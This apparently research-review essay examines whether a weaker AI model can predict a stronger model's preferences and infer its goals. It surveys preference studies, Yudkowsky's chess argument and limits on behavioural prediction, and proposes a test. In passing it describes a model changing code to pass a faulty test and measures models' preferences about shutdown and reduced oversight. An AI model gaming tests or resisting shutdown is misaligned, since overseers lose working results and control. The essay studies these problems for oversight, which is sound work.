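Knowing a target model's preferences helps to predict its behaviour only where those preferences affect it. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues tested for this effect at the UK government's AI Security Institute, using five frontier models from two companies. The paper doesn't name the models, so readers can't tell whether the more capable ones acted on their preferences more.

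The models compared all 2,556 possible pairs of 72 entities that could receive donations. They also ranked 36 of the entities directly, and these rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with those from the pairwise comparisons. In separate conversations, Slama and colleagues tested whether the models showed the same preferences when doing tasks for a user.

| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
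|---|---|
| Advising which of two entities to donate to | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less preferred entities in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | Slightly more accurate for preferred entities in two models, less accurate in one, no clear relation in two |
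| Completing agentic tasks to win money for an entity | No effect found in any model |

The close match for donation advice is not very surprising, because asking which entity a user should support is almost the same as asking which one the model prefers. The refusals are better evidence, because the models declined more often for entities they preferred less, even though nobody had asked them to express a preference by refusing.

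The clearest effect on the reading questions was tiny, with one model's accuracy rising from 88.9% for the entities it liked least to 89.5% for those it liked most. The agentic tests covered only ten entities per model, on 53 assistant tasks and 16 hacking challenges, and Slama and colleagues warn that these tests could have missed a small effect. They suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences when a user wants a task done. They also suggest that the rankings may reflect associations learned from text that have little influence on what a model does.

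Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences from models' answers to questions, then used them to predict the final round of economic games, where no later moves could complicate the choice. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would end up with. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but fitted utilities predict forced choices much more accurately.

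### How much depends on the way of asking

These gaps may mean that a measured preference depends partly on how the question is asked. Hung (2026) tested this in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* by asking eight models about the same 15 outcomes in five formats, five times each. The outcomes concerned the models themselves, such as being shut down, losing memory between conversations, or having less human oversight.

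In one format, the model made a forced choice, and in another it predicted its own forced choice. In two others, it collected points until a stated downside became too great, with the downside given in numbers or in words. In the last, it stated directly how much of one outcome it would trade for another. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too few usable answers, so the main analysis covers GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

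Hung divided the variation that distinguishes one model from another into a part that stayed the same across formats (0.0279) and a part that changed with the format (0.1963):

share that depends on the format = 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6%

The same calculation on 200 simulated datasets, in which the format had no effect, gave 27.8% on average and never more than 44.2%.

Agreement between formats depended on how similar they were. Averaged over the models, forced choices correlated at 0.99 with the models' predictions of those choices. But they correlated at only 0.01 with the points task that gave costs in numbers, and at −0.29 with the version that gave costs in words, though Hung can't rule out a wording error in that version. Someone who knew only how the models ranked these outcomes in forced choices could hardly have predicted which costs they would accept to collect points.

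This may help explain why earlier studies disagree about coherence. Hung cites work by Mikaelson and colleagues, who used a points task and found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of the model-category combinations they tested. Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence with forced choices. In Slama and colleagues' experiment, the two rankings that agreed well both came from asking directly about preferences.

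A few preferences stayed consistent when the format changed. Differences between models in how they valued human oversight had a reliability of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, above the 0.80 that researchers conventionally require for decisions about individual cases. Shutdown scored 0.31, while the deletion of a model's weights (its stored parameters) and the loss of its memory scored 0. Hung's study is small, with one author and five usable models, and a model's preferences about its own fate may be less settled than those about ordinary tasks. Even so, the study gives strong reason not to treat utilities from one format as a general guide to a model's choices.

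Models' preferences also vary with the setting. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Hung measured the same models' utilities in several deployment contexts and compared the exchange rates they imply, meaning how many units of one good a model values as much as one unit of another. These rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. At that factor, a model that valued one unit of a good as much as ten units of another might value it as much as about 25 units, or about four, in a different context. In a paper published by the US Federal Reserve Board, Palmer and colleagues (2025) found that most models split money equally in simple allocation games, but moved towards keeping more when the prompt hid the social side of the game.

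### Forecasting a stronger model's utilities

A search of preprints found no study in which a weaker model predicts a stronger model's fitted utilities. The closest evidence is Hung's comparison of different models' scores for the 15 outcomes, averaged over the five formats. It shows how well projection would have worked for Llama 3.1 70B, which is much older than the five models in the main analysis.

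The five newer models' scores correlated with one another at 0.77 on average. Llama's scores correlated with theirs at between 0.42 and 0.60, and with GPT-5.6 Sol's at 0.57. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, Llama and GPT-5.6 Sol would order two randomly chosen outcomes the same way about 69% of the time, compared with 78% for a typical pair of the newer models and 50% by chance. These figures are rough because they are based on only 15 outcomes. The true correlation between Llama and GPT-5.6 Sol could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

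A predictor with information on how recent models usually answer questions in a given format would probably do better. Hung's figures imply that, within one format, all five models shared about 69% of the repeatable variation in scores. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that the average across models was the best forecast of a model's behaviour.

Coherence makes a model easier to predict from a record of its choices. Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but a coherent model's choices between them depend on only 500 utilities. A modest sample of its choices is enough to predict most of the others, and the calculation doesn't need a language model. A stronger model can therefore be easier to predict than a weaker one, whose erratic choices would cause some prediction errors however long the record was.

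When an option is missing from the record, a language model is needed to read its description and estimate where the target would place it among the others. Without evidence about the target, a weak predictor will probably project its own preferences onto it, and the risk experiment shows that this can fail badly even when both models are from the same family. With such evidence, the predictor could in principle correct for the difference, for instance by taking into account that GPT-4o gives up more return for safety than the predictor would. Nobody seems to have tested whether a weak model can do this with fitted utilities. Llama 70B forecast GPT-4o's choices in ethical dilemmas poorly even after training on GPT-4o's answers, which is not encouraging.

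The record would also have to be recent, because finetuning can change a model's preferences. Buchanan and Foster finetuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of risk aversion, one near zero and one moderate, and its later choices closely matched each target.

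## What correct predictions would show about a stronger model's goals

Even if a weak model learned to forecast a strong model's choices, it might not know what the strong model is trying to achieve. A well-known argument about chess suggests that a weaker player can know a stronger player's aim without foreseeing its moves, but in that argument the aim is known from the start. Working back from correct forecasts to an unknown aim is much harder.

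### The argument from chess

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the argument in two essays, beginning with *Expected Creative Surprises* on 24 October 2008. In the second, *Belief in Intelligence*, he explains that when he calls Garry Kasparov a better chess player than some lesser grandmaster, he means that he expects Kasparov to win, though he can't say by which moves. He plays too badly to tell the two players apart, so he would guess the same move for either.

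His other example is being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict a single turn but can be confident of arriving, because the driver wants the passenger to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the roads.

The claim about moves is called Vinge's Principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a superhuman character and had it rejected as impossible to write. Anyone who knew every move that Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, would make could play at least as well by making those moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, restricts the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play. It doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, because a child can learn to play perfectly and no opponent can be better than that.

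The same reasoning limits imperfect forecasts. Suppose the target answers a share *t* of questions correctly, and the predictor forecasts its answers with accuracy *q*. By handing in its forecasts as its own answers, the predictor would score at least *t* + *q* − 1. If the best score it can reach by any means is *w*, then

forecast accuracy ≤ 1 − (*t* − *w*)

This ceiling is the same as the one for projection, but it applies to every forecasting method, as long as *w* is the best score possible with the same information. Explanations or records of the target's answers can raise the ceiling, because they may teach the predictor something about the task.

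Vinge's Principle doesn't limit how well a weaker agent can predict a stronger one's preferences. Someone who correctly predicts that Kasparov will choose tea over coffee doesn't become a better chess player by copying him. So the principle can't explain why Llama 70B predicted GPT-4o's choices in ethical dilemmas so badly.

A commenter on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later forum repost of the essay, objected that coin tosses are also unpredictable individually but predictable in total. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* contains an answer. It describes RandomBlue, a hypothetical program that picks each move at random, using the probabilities that an observer would give to Deep Blue's moves. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a strong one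 that the observer missed, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The observer therefore knows something about Deep Blue's aim and skill that the move probabilities leave out. For coins, by contrast, the chances of each toss determine the expected total.

A reader of the article on Vinge's Principle raised another objection, that a person could predict all of Deep Blue's moves by working through its program by hand. This is true in principle, but it would take impossibly long, and the person would be using Deep Blue's skill, which is equivalent to forecasting a model's choices by running the model.

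Unpredictability also doesn't show that the target is more capable. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) points out that a less competent system could surprise us if it searched among strategies that people find hard to think about.

### What the argument takes for granted

An observer of a chess game knows the players' goal before the first move because the rules define it. Yudkowsky says he can predict the result because he knows what Kasparov wants. Observers have no such rules for a language model, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that researchers still dispute which drives language models have, if they have any.

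An observer may know more about an agent's methods than about its goals. Arbital's example is a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could see that something very capable had built it to move power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. Many different goals would lead a model to gather information or acquire money, so a weak predictor could forecast those steps correctly and still not know which goal they served.

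The weaker predictor may also lack the concepts it needs. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of asking someone from the 10th century how people in the 20th would cool a house. They might suggest diverting a stream through the living room, but not an air conditioner. Even if they saw the blueprint for one, they wouldn't expect it to work, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature. This person understands the aim but not the means. A stronger agent's aim might also depend on a concept that the weaker one doesn't have.

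*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a way to translate an agent's goal into new concepts when the agent's own picture of the world changes. The method matches each state in the new picture to possible states in the old one, assigns a probability to each match, and gives the new state the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

The same calculation shows what a weak predictor could miss. Suppose a target values safe medicines at 1 and unsafe ones at 0, but the predictor can tell only whether a medicine passed its trial. If 95% of the medicines that passed are safe, the predictor's best translation values each of them at 0.95, and its forecasts will nearly always be right. If the target then moves to a market where only half of the medicines that passed are safe, the predictor will get many of the target's choices wrong and be unable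 to tell what those choices have in common.

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives more reason for optimism. It provides mathematical conditions under which one agent can guarantee that its concepts are functions of another's, and the guarantee still holds if the conditions are slightly violated. But it assumes that both agents already make the same predictions about what they observe. A much weaker model wouldn't make the same predictions as a stronger one, so the result is least useful when the capability gap is largest.

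### From correct forecasts back to the goal

A predictor that doesn't know a stronger model's goal in advance has to infer it from behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. For example, an observer who sees a strong model repair software could be considering two goals that would both explain the repairs.

| Situation | Options | Choice if the goal is a working program | Choice if the goal is passing the tests |
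|---|---|---|---|
| Observed: a function rounds the wrong way | Correct the rounding, or leave it | Correct it | Correct it |
| Observed: a missing file crashes the program and fails a test | Handle the missing file, or reword the error message | Handle it | Handle it |
| New: a test expects the wrong answer | Keep the correct code and report the test, or make the code give the wrong answer | Keep the code | Change the code |

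Two predictors that assume different goals would both be right in every observed case, and thousands more cases of the same kind wouldn't show which goal is correct. If one task in 200 has faulty tests, the predictor with the wrong goal will still be right 99.5% of the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that it has the right goal, because the two predictors differ only on the tasks with faulty tests.

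When an agent has done very little, its behaviour can be consistent with almost every goal. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), language models used an agent's first moves with a set of blocks to judge what it was trying to build. After one move, a model narrowed 21 candidate goals to eight in one case, but in others it rated every candidate equally likely. Those equal ratings were reasonable, because picking up one block can be the first step in building many different towers.

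Seeing more of an agent's behaviour makes its goal easier to predict, but errors remain common. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), the best trained predictor identified an agent's goal correctly 13.9% of the time from the first tenth of its path and 58.5% of the time from the first nine tenths. For agents it hadn't seen in training, the figures were 11.7% and 60.4%, so what it had learned about inferring goals carried over to new agents. The task in both studies was also easier than inferring a language model's goals, because the researchers knew which goals were possible.

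*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* observes that several different sets of beliefs and goals might predict the same behavior in every situation anyone cares about, with no further fact about which set the system has. This ambiguity would be harmless for an overseer, who cares only about cases where the candidate goals lead to different actions, such as the faulty test.

### The limits that Bellot and colleagues prove

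Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can deduce about an AI's choices in a new environment, under assumptions that favour the observer. They assume the AI acts as if it has a model of cause and effect and picks the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. Its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer knows what the utility is and has seen every available decision tried at least sometimes.

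Even then, the choice in a new environment can remain undetermined. In their example, an AI picks one of two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. There are five equally common types of patient, and the AI can't tell them apart. The next table shows which types recover under two world models that the AI might have.

| | World model 1 | World model 2 |
|---|---|---|
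| Types with good blood pressure | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 |
| Recover on treatment A, as observed | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| Recover on treatment B, as observed | 1, 2 and 4 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| Recover on A if a second drug gives everyone good blood pressure | 4 only | 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| Recover on B if a second drug gives everyone good blood pressure | 1, 3, 4 and 5 | 1 and 4 |

Before the second drug is introduced, the two models make identical predictions, and treatment B is better. When every patient takes the second drug, an AI with the first model expects B to cure 80% of patients and A 20%, so it chooses B. An AI with the second model expects A to cure 80% and B 40%, so it chooses A. Even knowing the goal and having complete data, the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

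Their first theorem says exactly when an observer can rule a decision out after a change of this kind. With no other information about the patient, the observer can be sure that the AI won't choose A if

(share of B's patients who already had good blood pressure and recovered) + (share of A's patients who already had it and did not recover) > 1

In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer can't rule out A. Neither share can exceed the proportion of patients who already had good blood pressure, so a guarantee is possible only if this new condition already held in more than half of the observed cases. If it had held for 90% of patients, and the two shares were 0.8 and 0.6, the sum would be 1.4 and the observer could be certain of B.

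Watching the AI in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something has changed and the observer doesn't know how, no amount of past behaviour lets the observer rule out any decision. They also show that an observer can never tell from behaviour alone whether an AI regards its decisions as fair, when fairness is defined by how a person would have fared in a different group.

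All of this assumes that the observer knows the AI's goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned a proxy, a goal that is only correlated with the intended one. If the observer doesn't know how closely the two goals agree, past behaviour rules out no preference the AI might have in the new environment. If the observer knows that the proxy is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the patient is healthy, it can infer a little about those preferences, but less than if it knew the goal.

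These limits apply to any predictor that sees only behaviour, however capable it is, so a weak model that fails in a new environment may have failed for a reason unrelated to the capability gap. The limits are on certainty, and a predictor can still guess well if it knows which world models and goals are likely. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* suggests that such guesses often work with strong targets, since forecasts carried over to a new framing or subject still explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in those targets' decisions.

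### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness

A researcher might want to know whether a model is pursuing a goal at all before asking which one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The paper measures goal-directedness by how well the assumption that a system is pursuing a certain utility function predicts its behaviour.

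Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right. They model a cheese-seeking mouse as one that gets the cheese with a certain reliability and is otherwise as random as possible. They then choose the reliability that fits the real mouse best and calculate

goal-directedness = average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this model − average log-probability under random guessing

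A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any system whose actions can't affect the outcome.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their objections are weak. For example, they point out that when there is no cheese, a mouse looking for it behaves just like one wandering at random. But MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both mice a score of 0, as Rajcic and Søgaard concede in a footnote, which seems right when the behaviour contains no evidence either way.

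Their objection about detail is much harder to answer. A mouse that heads for the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. If two descriptions of the goal predict the same moves, the measure gives them the same score. The software model above would get the maximum score both for wanting a working program and for wanting to pass the tests. The measure also gives 0.19 to a mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time, because it treats reliable failure at a goal as evidence of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest making such scores negative.

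Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the method treats each agent as if it were alone. When two mice compete for one piece of cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculations soon become impractical. This limitation matters for language models that negotiate or work in teams.

They doubt that looking inside a model would settle the question. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, because many arrangements of weights can produce the same behaviour, and researchers usually examine a network's activity instead. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B as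 it moved through a maze. From its activity they could recover a rough map, including the positions of the model and the goal square, and some of the model's planned moves.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. MacDermott and colleagues justify talk of goals by its usefulness in prediction, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful as long as nobody takes them to describe a property of the system alone. So in studies of weak predictors, the claim that "the predictor knows the target's goal" is too vague to test. A testable claim would name the alternative goals and the situations where they lead to different choices.

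### Four explanations of a correct forecast

A weak model could correctly predict a strong model's choice in at least four ways, and only the last involves the strong model's goal.

The simplest alternative explanation for correct predictions is projection, where the predictor forecasts the choice it would make itself. To rule this out, researchers can train two copies of the stronger model towards opposing goals and ask the predictor about both. Projection would produce the same forecast for each copy, so it can't be right about both when they choose differently.

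Shared training can produce correct forecasts even when the predictor itself would have chosen differently. The predictor may have read a lot about how AI assistants behave and forecast what a typical one would do. To test for this, experimenters can give the predictor a different target's record without telling it about the swap. If its forecasts for the real target remain just as accurate, it was relying on what models have in common. Assigning each target's goal at random also helps, because general knowledge about AI models couldn't reveal which goal a target received.

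The predictor may instead have picked up a surface pattern in the record, such as the target usually choosing the longer option or the one that contains the word "honest". Researchers can test for this by changing the wording, order and length of the options while keeping their consequences the same. They can also fit a simple statistical formula to the words and see whether it predicts the choices as well as the predictor.

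Arghal and colleagues applied the first kind of test to a target model, GPT-OSS-20B. When they rotated or reflected the maze, the model performed about as well as before, as it should if it is heading for the goal square. But when they left a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. A predictor could have anticipated this attraction by noticing that the model tends to go for keys, but not by knowing only its goal. Surface regularities like this can be real facts about a target, so a predictor needs to know them as well as the goal.

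The remaining explanation is that the predictor represents the target's goal and works out what it implies. Researchers can test this with new situations in which the goal favours an option unlike any the target chose before. If the predictor keeps forecasting the old kind of choice, it wasn't using the goal. Correct forecasts would be good evidence for the explanation but not proof, because some other rule might also fit the new cases. Researchers could also find the activity inside the predictor that seems to represent the target's goal and alter it to represent a different one. If the explanation is right, the forecasts should change to match the new goal in every situation, even when the situations share no wording.

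### A decisive experiment

An experiment could distinguish between the four explanations if its designers chose the target's goal themselves. Arghal and colleagues note that, in theory, an observer who can design an agent's environments can identify its goal, but only if the agent pursues that goal perfectly and keeps it in every new environment. Language models don't meet these conditions, so training a target towards a known goal is safer. Buchanan and Foster's finetuning of Llama 3.1 8B towards chosen levels of risk aversion suggests this is feasible.

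The task might be planning deliveries. The experimenters finetune several copies of a strong model, each towards a randomly assigned goal, such as minimizing the longest wait or keeping costs down. To measure the capability gap, they tell the unmodified strong model and the weak predictor which goal to pursue, and compare their plans. If the longest wait in the strong model's plans is typically 5% above the best possible, and in the predictor's plans 30% above, the predictor is clearly worse at the task, by a measure that doesn't depend on either model's own goals.

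The predictor then reads a few hundred of one target's past choices between ready-made plans. The experimenters arrange the record so that 95% of the chosen plans leave from the north depot. In the other 5%, the target chose a plan from the south depot because its longest wait was shorter than any other plan's. Without these cases, the record would fit both the goal of minimizing the longest wait and the rule of choosing the north depot, and even an ideal predictor would have to guess which one the target follows.

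Before the test, the experimenters find out which plans the predictor would choose for itself and which ones other models usually choose. They keep only the cases where each of the four explanations implies a different plan. In this example, the predictor favours a short average wait, and most other models favour the cheapest plan.

| Plan | Average wait | Longest wait | Cost | Depot | Explanation that leads to this forecast |
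|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes | 70 minutes | $120 | South | Projection |
| 2 | 28 minutes | 65 minutes | $80 | South | Shared training |
| 3 | 26 minutes | 60 minutes | $110 | North | Surface regularity |
| 4 | 25 minutes | 40 minutes | $105 | South | Representation of the goal |

A predictor guessing at random would name each of the four plans about a quarter of the time. With 200 cases, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, so a predictor that named plan 4 in 40% of cases would be doing more than guessing. Giving the predictor another target's record should then change its forecasts to fit that target's goal.

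The experimenters also have to run the target on the same cases, because training may have given it a proxy for the intended goal. If the target chooses plan 4 only 60% of the time, a predictor that always forecasts plan 4 describes the experimenters' intent more accurately than the target's behavior. The most informative cases would be those where the target departs from its intended goal and the predictor forecasts that departure.

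In the first stage, the waits and costs are given, so forecasting takes little skill. A second stage would test the chess argument. The target receives only a map and a list of orders and writes its own route. The predictor forecasts the exact route and whether the longest wait will be shorter than in the best plan the predictor can make. If Yudkowsky is right, the predictor should usually get the route wrong but forecast the comparison of waits correctly. If a predictor chose plan 4 in the first stage but fails at both forecasts here, that would show it can identify the target's goal but not how well the target can achieve it.

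A last variation would give the target a goal that the predictor can't recognise. For example, the target might learn to prefer plans that still work after any one road closes, a property that the predictor identifies no better than chance. The predictor should then fail even in the first stage. The experimenters could next teach it to recognise such plans without showing it any more of the target's choices. If its forecasts improved, they would know that it had failed because it lacked the concept.
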